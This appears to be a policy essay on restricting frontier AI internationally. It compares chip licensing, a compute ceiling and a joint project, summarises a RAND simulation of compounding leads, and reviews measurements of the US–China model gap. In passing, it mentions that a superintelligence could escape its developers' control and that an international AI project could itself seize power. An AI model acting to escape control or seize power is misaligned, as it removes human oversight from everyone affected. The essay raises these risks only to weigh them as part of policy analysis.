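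This plan depends on controlling the supply of chips, which Horowitz and Kahn doubt any cartel could do reliably. Belfield gives a good reason to think one could, at least for the near future. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each dual-use item that the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. But this concentration would also give the chip suppliers a great deal of power over everyone else, and anyone with a certificate would still need the money to build a data centre.

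Even a certified country might not reach the frontier. The same paper suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a public-private partnership that would eventually absorb the remaining projects. A certified country outside that alliance could buy chips and still have no say in the most important project.

### Those who want some states to stay ahead

Some people accept that a restriction would help certain states keep their lead, and think it should. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for example, called for an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

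The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei thought democracies might turn even a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and he called the hopeful version of this an "eternal 1991".

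He fears that autocracies would use powerful AI to dominate other countries and make themselves impossible to overthrow, so if somebody is going to have a lasting advantage, he would rather it were governments that voters can remove. On this view, a lead that adversaries cannot reverse is a success. Leopold Aschenbrenner reasons similarly in his plan to offer China a deal once America has clearly won.

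Amodei's proposed entente answers the critics better for some excluded states than for others. An autocracy could join only by giving up the contest. A poor democracy could join at once and would have good reason to, since it would share the benefits. But it would then depend on a coalition whose strategy it had agreed to support and whose leading governments its voters could not remove, so it would not have much protection if it later disagreed.

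Scher and colleagues have a different objection to racing ahead while slowing opponents. They believe nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a democratic winner could lose control of it as easily as an autocratic one.

Amodei's emphasis has since changed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still opposed selling advanced chips to China, but he also wanted firm limits on how democracies use AI on their own citizens. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed the commitments that he and other company leaders then made.

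The democracies could slow their own AI development and stay just as far ahead if they kept restricting chips. But Amodei would be much closer to supporting a common ceiling if global cooperation limited China and the United States equally.

### A ceiling that binds the leaders

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed plan for such a ceiling. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations everywhere, including in the United States and China, and requires permission for runs above 10²². The ceiling was already below the frontier at the time, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models built before the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up America's technological lead.

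A limit on computing power would not stop the compounding by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. Their draft therefore also bans research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or make AI chips more efficient. They think this ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would still find it the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can work on an idea in private.

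If the bans held, AI could no longer improve its own successors. Companies could still run existing models, sell their services, and develop specialised systems for medicine or robotics, so some ordinary economic advantages would continue to grow.

The paper's estimates suggest how much the scope of the ceiling matters. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ceiling on every country would stop followers from overtaking the leader, but they could still reach the same limit for new models.

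Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept this. They found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute. When governments gave up biological weapons, for example, they already had nuclear ones.

The MIRI draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The treaty is awkward for the sceptics because battleships were then the main measure of sea power. But it did not limit the number of cruisers or submarines, so navies could keep building those. It also allowed Japan only three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

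Timing may decide which form of restriction is available. A government that doesn't know whether it will win a race has reason to want limits on everybody, in case it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a government to want fewer limits, or limits that keep others out, as it becomes more confident of winning. They conclude that a ceiling would be easiest to agree on before any country has pulled far ahead. By the time the excluded states are most worried about a permanent lead, the leaders may be willing to discuss only a licence.

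A ceiling that keeps everyone level is also risky, because it could leave many competitors just short of a transformative advance, each able to win by cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that this would intensify the race, whereas a large lead might discourage rivals from trying. So equality would preserve an excluded state's chance to compete, but it could also make the agreement less stable.

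### What the ceiling leaves to the strongest

Critics can reply that a ceiling makes today's inequality permanent. The MIRI draft does leave much of it in place. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the training limit, and their owners could keep using them. Anyone can run the ones that developers have released openly. Under the draft, governments would gain access to the others only if they had trained them or the owner agreed. The leading states would also keep their data centres and the companies that run them, although inspectors would monitor how they used the chips.

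Members could usually buy AI chips from each other. Buying chipmaking equipment would be harder, because an Executive Council would have to approve every sale unanimously and would consider the risk that the buyer would later withdraw. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. A follower could therefore become a larger user of AI while still depending on other countries for its hardware.

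The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It could admit others, chosen through negotiations that would reflect each country's bargaining position. In the meantime, a training run above 10²² operations in Brazil or France would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. The council could amend the agreement alone. Other members of the agreement could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote on amendments.

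The nuclear treaty gives its members unequal obligations and lets many of them block amendments. The MIRI draft nearly reverses this by setting equal limits on training but giving states very unequal control over the rules. The two leading states could exceed the training limit without breaking the agreement or getting any excluded state's consent, either by agreeing to raise the limit or by letting the technical body they oversee authorise an exception.

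One of the leaders might also break the restriction alone. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach the training limit. If training scaled up perfectly, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the limit in less than three hours and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days. Only a state that already had such a data centre could move this fast, so the limit would stop the leaders from racing but preserve their ability to resume.

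Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They prefer to keep the chips under continuous inspection. Inspectors could limit the connections between chips so that the chips were suitable for running models but not for training them, and might eventually be able to switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues also mention devices that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, though their draft does not require them.

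These safeguards protect the two leaders from each other better than they protect everyone else. The organisation proposed in the draft would give all its information to the American and Chinese governments. A surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could veto one on its own territory. The right to use force against a dangerous project would also favour the leaders, since few other members could attack an American or Chinese data centre.

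The defence of the draft is that, on the present course, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from keeping power permanently. On this argument, an excluded state would be better off with the inequality of 2025, even under rules that two other countries controlled, than with a gap that multiplied every few years. The argument fails if the leaders would soon have agreed to lift the ceiling for themselves, or if the gap would have stayed small without an agreement.

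### One project in place of many

An international monopoly would let a single body keep improving frontier AI for the benefit of all nations. The idea goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan. The report argued that inspections alone could not provide security.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think this might require less intrusive monitoring than a ceiling. Inspectors would have to ensure that nobody outside the project had enough computing power to build transformative AI, but they wouldn't have to check whether every training run was permitted. If AI gives large advantages to scale, the project's lead might be enough to discourage competitors.

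A monopoly would therefore preserve the compounding and, by design, make it impossible for outsiders to challenge the lead. The critics' objection to permanent dominance would then depend on who controlled the project. A state with a secure vote and share of the output might not need to catch up, because it could seek better terms from inside. States without these guarantees would have one supplier instead of several, which would leave them worse off than under most licences.

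The main risk is that a few governments could capture the project, or that the project itself could seize power. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries in the Global South to be reluctant to trust richer ones with it. They suggest putting its data centres where any major power could destroy them, or designing the system so that no training run could start without the consent of several major powers. Either measure would help the United States and China restrain each other, but a country such as Bolivia would lack the missiles to destroy the data centres and probably wouldn't be among the powers whose consent was required.

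A project can be called international and still exclude many countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, the two might get so far ahead that even other great powers could not hope to catch up. Belfield argues that a project run by the United States and its allies would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. That may be true, but for Brazil or China such a project would work much like a licence for a few.

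A ceiling might also be a step towards a joint project. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. Under their draft, the Executive Council would decide when to make that change, so other countries would need to secure their place in the project before the halt began. Even then, they might later lose it. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that international institutions usually reflect the balance of power when they were created, and that governments contest them more as that balance shifts. If the project succeeded in building transformative AI, that could itself shift the balance, and other members might no longer have much reason to respect the votes of some founding members.

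## What a simulation says about when a lead becomes permanent

The positions described so far differ over how strongly a lead reinforces itself and how fast followers reduce it. Sytsma combined both effects in a model that RAND published in February 2026. The model includes only a leader and a follower, with no treaty between them, but many terms that a tiered regime might include would strengthen or weaken one of its feedbacks.

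### Four gaps and three equations

The model tracks four gaps between the two blocs. The technology gap (Δx) compares how productive their methods are, including their AI. The deployment gap (Δz) compares how much extra labour they get from deploying AI. The hardware gap (Δh) compares the chips, data centres and power they have for running AI, and the capital gap (Δκ) compares their other machinery and buildings per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

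The gap in income per person depends on three of these:

Δy = 0.3 Δκ + 0.7 (Δx + Δz)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, the capital gap matches the productivity gap (Δx + Δz), and a tenfold lead in productivity brings a tenfold lead in income. If capital builds up slowly, the same lead at first brings only a fivefold lead in income, which grows to tenfold as the leader invests.

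Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(0, Δz − Δh)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts for a set number of months and then fades.

In the first equation, λx matters most. If it is negative, followers copy the leader and the technology gap closes. At λx = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up further progress and the gap widens, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. The β term represents learning from use. A bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run, so this term uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

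In the second equation, ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. λz is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader eventually runs out of new uses. The τ term slows the leader's deployment when deployment gets ahead of the hardware. In the third equation, μ measures how much a richer bloc adds to its hardware, and λh is negative because followers also build hardware.

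### When a lead feeds itself

Suppose that the head start has ended and hardware is plentiful. The deployment gap stops changing when the push from better technology equals the pull from catch-up, which happens when Δz = (ρ/|λz|) Δx. Putting this into the first equation gives

dΔx/dt = (λx + βρ/|λz|) Δx.

The lead grows if the bracket is positive and fades if it is negative. This shortcut gives the right threshold but not the exact speed at which the lead changes. A positive λx makes the bracket positive whatever the other values are. The lead can still grow when λx is negative if wide use improves the technology faster than followers can copy it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it requires βρ to exceed λx × λz. For example, if λx is −0.15, λz is −0.2 and ρ is 0.5, β must be above 0.06.

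When hardware is scarce, the leader has to pay for more of it before it can use more AI. With fast capital, the lead then grows if βμ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). If λx is again −0.15, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to be above 0.45. A shortage therefore makes it much harder for a lead to reinforce itself, but a rich enough leader can still outbuild its rival, and the shortage then holds back the follower more than the leader. Slow capital gives less protection than a shortage, because when hardware is plentiful it delays the income gap but can't stop a lead that is already reinforcing itself.

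The gaps are logarithms, so each time a gap doubles, the underlying ratio is squared. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. If the logarithm grows at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, a 30% lead in income becomes a hundredfold lead in about nine and a half years. The leader's growth advantage rises with the size of its lead, as in Davidson's argument about accelerating growth.

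### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. The study covers head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and with slow capital. Sytsma ran each of these eight cases 500 times, simulating 20 years per run.

The simulated head starts have larger effects than their lengths suggest. Each year of a head start adds between 0 and 1 to each of the technology, deployment and hardware gaps. At the midpoint of 0.5, a two-year head start with fast capital makes the leader about seven times richer before any feedback takes effect, and a three-month head start makes it 28% richer. By contrast, a two-year lag at today's growth rates would leave a follower only a few per cent poorer.

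The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start or the speed of capital. Those two factors mainly affected how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.

| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
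| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap across all eight cases, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. The flywheel starts easily in the equations, but hardware soon limits wider use. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

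In the remaining 28% of runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. The average income ratio in these runs was only 1.3. This is probably an average of logarithms, because about one run in a hundred ended between fiftyfold and a hundredfold, which would have pulled an ordinary average well above 1.3. Even so, the typical follower in this group was not much poorer than the leader after 20 years. Sytsma classes these runs as decisive economic advantages because the feedback favours the leader, but a government in one of them might see little more than a modest lead. So the share of runs in which a lead grows is a poor guide to how many followers would be in serious trouble within a generation.

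### Intervening at a fivefold gap

A government that regrets signing a treaty will probably notice the problem late, so the study's tests of late intervention fit its situation best. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and restarted each from the point where the leader first became five times richer than the follower. The follower then adopted one of two policies for the remaining years.

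Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies and infrastructure that the leader needs in order to expand. Its medium version reduces β and μ by a fifth, makes hardware shortages 40% more restrictive, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version reduces ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

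| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where medium denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delayed it by an average of 0.9 years with self-reinforcement and 4.9 years without. Medium containment produced no measurable delay with self-reinforcement and a delay of 0.8 years without. Containment works poorly against self-reinforcement because it does not change λx and affects only what happens after the technology has improved.

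Denial did poorly partly because it lowered λx only slightly, by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 in the weak, medium and strong versions. Positive values of λx run up to 0.50, so these cuts remove self-reinforcement in 4%, 8% and 12% of that range. The success rates were similar, at 3.0%, 6.2% and 11.5%. The match is partly luck, since a policy can also succeed by pushing the hundredfold gap past year 20. But it suggests that a policy with a much larger effect on λx would have done much better. The study doesn't estimate how large an effect real export controls would have.

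The more encouraging results, for runs without self-reinforcement, come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. This fits the runs with self-reinforcement fairly well, since strong denial in those runs prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it began early and 11.5% if it began when the gap was fivefold. It fits the other runs less well, since strengthening late denial from weak to strong raised its success rate from 30% to 93%, while starting strong denial somewhat later reduced its success only slightly.

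### Whether excluded states could carry out these policies

In the model, the follower imposes denial on the leader, but in practice the leader has usually imposed it on the follower. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the American government adopt versions of both policies by keeping American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development and by limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure.

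Even a leader may find denial difficult. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, argues that China has cut the American lead in frontier models from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls. This narrowing doesn't show how large the lead would have been without the controls, but it gives states with fewer tools little reason to expect success.

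A few excluded states make lithography machines, memory chips or other scarce parts, and could refuse to supply the leaders. Together they might impose something close to full-stack denial, though states outside the chip supply chain would have no parts to withhold. Denial would be much harder once the leaders were five times richer, because the leaders could then pay for substitutes, offer one supplier a better deal than the others, or cut the whole group off from their AI.

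Containment is the only policy most excluded states could manage. It is more widely available because these states make up many of the markets that the leaders would want to sell to. They could agree on common standards and buy their AI elsewhere. But they would lose the use of the best systems, which is how Leicht's middle powers end up with closed and uncompetitive economies. Even then, if progress is self-reinforcing, they would have less than a 1% chance of preventing a hundredfold gap.

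A government that regretted signing would probably hire researchers, copy what it could, and pool its resources with others before it tried either policy. The equations contain only differences between the blocs, so faster copying by the follower would lower λx, just as slower progress by the leader would. The same CNAS report advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. An excluded state could attempt this too, and if it worked, it would lower λx, the parameter that matters most.

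A tiered regime would push λx the other way by making copying harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that learns from the leader by closing a fixed share of the capability gap each month. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and longer if a restriction cuts off that learning. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements. Copying in the example closes about 10.6% of the gap each month, several times faster than Sytsma allows even at the most favourable λx, although the two models measure different gaps.

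A treaty could therefore make a lead grow when it would otherwise have faded, just by blocking copying. A cap on the leaders' own research would lower λx and might make a growing lead fade instead. Sytsma's runs can't show how likely either change is, because they include no treaty and test only the follower's denial and containment policies.

### What the percentages measure

An early lead in AGI becomes a hundredfold income gap in roughly half of the simulation runs. That share depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, so it is not the probability of such a gap in the real world.

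| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying or self-reinforcement (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; estimates of automated AI research |
| Learning from use (β) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Better technology leading to wider use (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Catch-up in deployment (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Catch-up in hardware (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
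| Income feeding into hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending today; wartime mobilisation |

Values of λx were drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws were above zero and assumed self-reinforcing progress. Within the ranges used, a positive λx always makes the lead grow, whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. The lead grew in roughly 80% of runs, and the choice of range for λx guaranteed that result in most of them.

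Readers can replace that assumption with their own. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5%). For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will reinforce itself in this way, the overall share of runs reaching that gap is about 42%. At 10%, it is about 13%. The result therefore depends heavily on this one judgement, though it also depends on the other ranges, two of which have no data behind them. The evidence for the judgement is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls that evidence suggestive but highly uncertain.

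The upper limit on λx is also less certain than it looks. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year, equivalent to doubling every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this four times faster for the leader alone. For simplicity, Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. This gives a limit of 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If a twentieth of the speed-up survived instead of a quarter, the limit would be about 0.1.

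Another problem is that this calculation gives the amount by which the leader's technology outgrows the follower's each year, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. When it is ten times as good, a λx of 0.5 gives the leader a growth advantage of 1.15 a year, more than twice what the calculation supports. Correcting this would not remove the danger, because a constant advantage of 0.53 could still produce a hundredfold technology gap in under nine years. But the advantage would no longer rise with the lead, and followers whose copying sped up as they fell further behind could eventually hold the gap steady.

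The simulation is still useful. RAND lists the study on its *exploratory modeling* page, and Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains that a related RAND method runs many scenarios to improve decisions, not predictions. Sytsma likewise presents the results as an account of how competition might behave, not a forecast. The most useful finding is the contrast between runs with and without self-reinforcement, because it depends much less on how often each kind of run occurred.

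### What the model leaves out

The main version assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a country can keep adding AI workers without running short of people for tasks that only they can do. Sytsma also derives a version in which people remain partly necessary. In that version, extra AI adds less while human work is still important, and gaps in deployment have a weaker effect on income. He finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, but he supports this with algebra and reports no new simulations. Changing the assumption could have a considerable effect, as it did in Latham-Proença's model of delayed adoption when machines took over only some tasks.

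The equations are also linear, with parameters that stay fixed during a run. A follower a hundred times poorer than the leader therefore closes the same proportion of the gap each year as one only slightly behind, even though it has far more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and some that now grow without limit would settle at a very large but finite size. Nelson and Phelps's equation also gives a finite gap when the leader grows steadily. A finite gap would help to answer the claim that the gap never stops widening, but a follower could still be stuck at a fiftieth of the leader's income.

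Because the simulation has only two blocs, excluded states can't pool their resources, play one leader against another, or sell to a third party. The result can be very different when several blocs exchange ideas. In one scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), no bloc can sustain accelerating AI progress alone, but exchange between the leading blocs makes it possible. If that scenario is right, a leader that cut itself off could lose the self-reinforcement that was supposed to make its lead permanent. Two leaders that licensed only each other, roughly as a tiered regime would arrange, could keep it.

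Another simulation reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about followers. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps a stable lead over China while AI assists people. Once AI works independently, output depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. China could catch up this way because of its size, which an average excluded state would lack. Still, a model can include highly capable AI without implying that the first country to get it stays ahead.

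The follower in Sytsma's model also never threatens or bargains. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that in a simple one-round game between the United States and China, each side's best move is to sabotage the other. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Sytsma and Alvin Moon, suggests arrangements that would tie a state's position after AGI to how it behaved beforehand. Sytsma's model also assumes that every AI system works as intended, which favours whoever deploys the most AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries better prepared for repeated AI failures could outperform those that won the initial race.

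Sytsma is not entirely consistent about permanence. He writes that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, because conditions can change and rivals can in principle contest it. But the report's opening page calls falling behind "essentially permanent", and his summary refers to runs that reached "permanent economic dominance". The model can support only the more cautious claim, because it stops after 20 years and its feedbacks never change. It can show a lead becoming very hard to reverse within the period that a government cares about, but not that the lead lasts for ever. The median self-reinforcing run that reached a hundredfold gap did so after about ten years. If the ally that regretted signing after fifteen years were the follower in that run, it would already have been a hundred times poorer than the leader for about five years.

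## What the gap between AI leaders and followers looks like now

Sytsma had to guess how fast a follower learns from a leader, because nobody has observed an AI lead over twenty years. Researchers have about four years of test results, mostly comparing American and Chinese developers. The gap in these results is roughly four to nine months, depending on who measures it and how.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both compare models across many subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Some of these comparisons set closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, against open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This comes close to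 comparing the United States with China, since the leading American models are closed and nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open-weight.

| Source | Follower | Subject | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | General capability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
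| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

### How the measurements work

Epoch combines scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single index. To measure how far China lags on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no more than one point higher. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

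The lag varies a good deal around its average. In the second half of 2025, the best Chinese scores stayed close to 145 while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The lag grows by a day every day that the follower's best score doesn't improve, then drops suddenly when the follower releases a better model. A reading from a single month is therefore poor evidence of a trend. The scores also have margins of error of about plus or minus three points.

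For open-weight models in 2026, Epoch AI used a more forgiving rule. It re-estimated the index many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those trials. This gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model to score higher on the best estimate gives a lag of six. Open models trailed by an average of eight points over the period, slightly more than the American frontier gained in the seven months from April to November 2025. Six months is therefore probably the fairer figure to compare with the seven months for Chinese models.

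AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer exercises in which they had to attack a simulated network on their own. One of the longer exercises is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the longer exercises it matched a model from November 2025. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

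AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI doesn't predict that it will stay narrow. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed, and the followers' models it tested had caught up only with systems from before those jumps. Later results are similar or slightly worse for followers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 that fit the same range, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

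CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a well-known mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the scores.

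CAISI's scores also show how much difference eight months makes. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If the Chinese model solves a task half the time, the American one should solve it about 93% of the time.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an Artificial Analysis index, 28% below the best American model's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.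 New American models explain some of the change, but the figures come from different tests, and Artificial Analysis had just revised its method. A percentage gap can also shrink only because the leader has nearly reached a test's maximum score.

### What the public tests miss

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate that open-weight models lag by four months may be too low. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's estimate, the actual lag would be close to the eight months that CAISI found.

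Unreleased models are harder to account for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, by the writer's personal estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. A hidden lead matters more in this debate than in most, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and a government might use one for hacking, before outsiders know it exists.

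The tests are also backward-looking, because they show how long ago the leaders had what the followers have now. A government that hopes to catch up wants to know how long it will take to get what the leaders have now. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two gaps are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace. If the leaders have just sped up, the forward-looking gap may be longer, and nobody can measure it until the followers reach the leaders' current level. For example, OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model in Epoch's data had passed it by December.

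### Why a steady lag settles so little

Even if the true lag is seven months and stays there, we can't infer how the gap in power is changing from the facts each side can cite. People who expect catch-up can point out that Chinese companies have kept pace with much richer rivals, and people who expect a permanent lead can reply that no Chinese model has ever held first place in Epoch's data.

According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the ratio would rise to 11, but Epoch would still report a seven-month lag. The ability to complete longer tasks adds to economic or military strength only when someone uses the systems.

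Two opposing forces also produce the steady lag, and a tiered regime would change both. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese rivals. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The evidence for that share is scarce and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

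ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain even more from the leaders than this, because distillation is only one way of learning from them. A developer a few months behind can also buy the leaders' training data for a fraction of the original price, adopt methods the leaders have already shown to work, and benefit from gossip, published research and theft. On these estimates, a regime that stopped all copying would roughly double the lag, to 13 or 14 months. That would be a serious loss for the follower, but the lag would be far from permanent.

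The same estimates suggest that computing power alone extends a lead slowly. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relationship held, the leaders would need a 256-fold advantage to extend their lead to 26 months. For their lead to compound, they would need either an advantage in computing power that kept multiplying or some other source of progress, such as AI that does AI research.

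China is also an unusual follower. It has large technology companies and more trained researchers than almost any other country, and a tiered regime might well place it among the leading states. Epoch's index contains few strong models from other followers. Mistral, a French company, released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9, about the level of an Anthropic model from the previous October and 12 points below o3. Most countries have no entry, so the index can't be used to measure their lag in building frontier AI.

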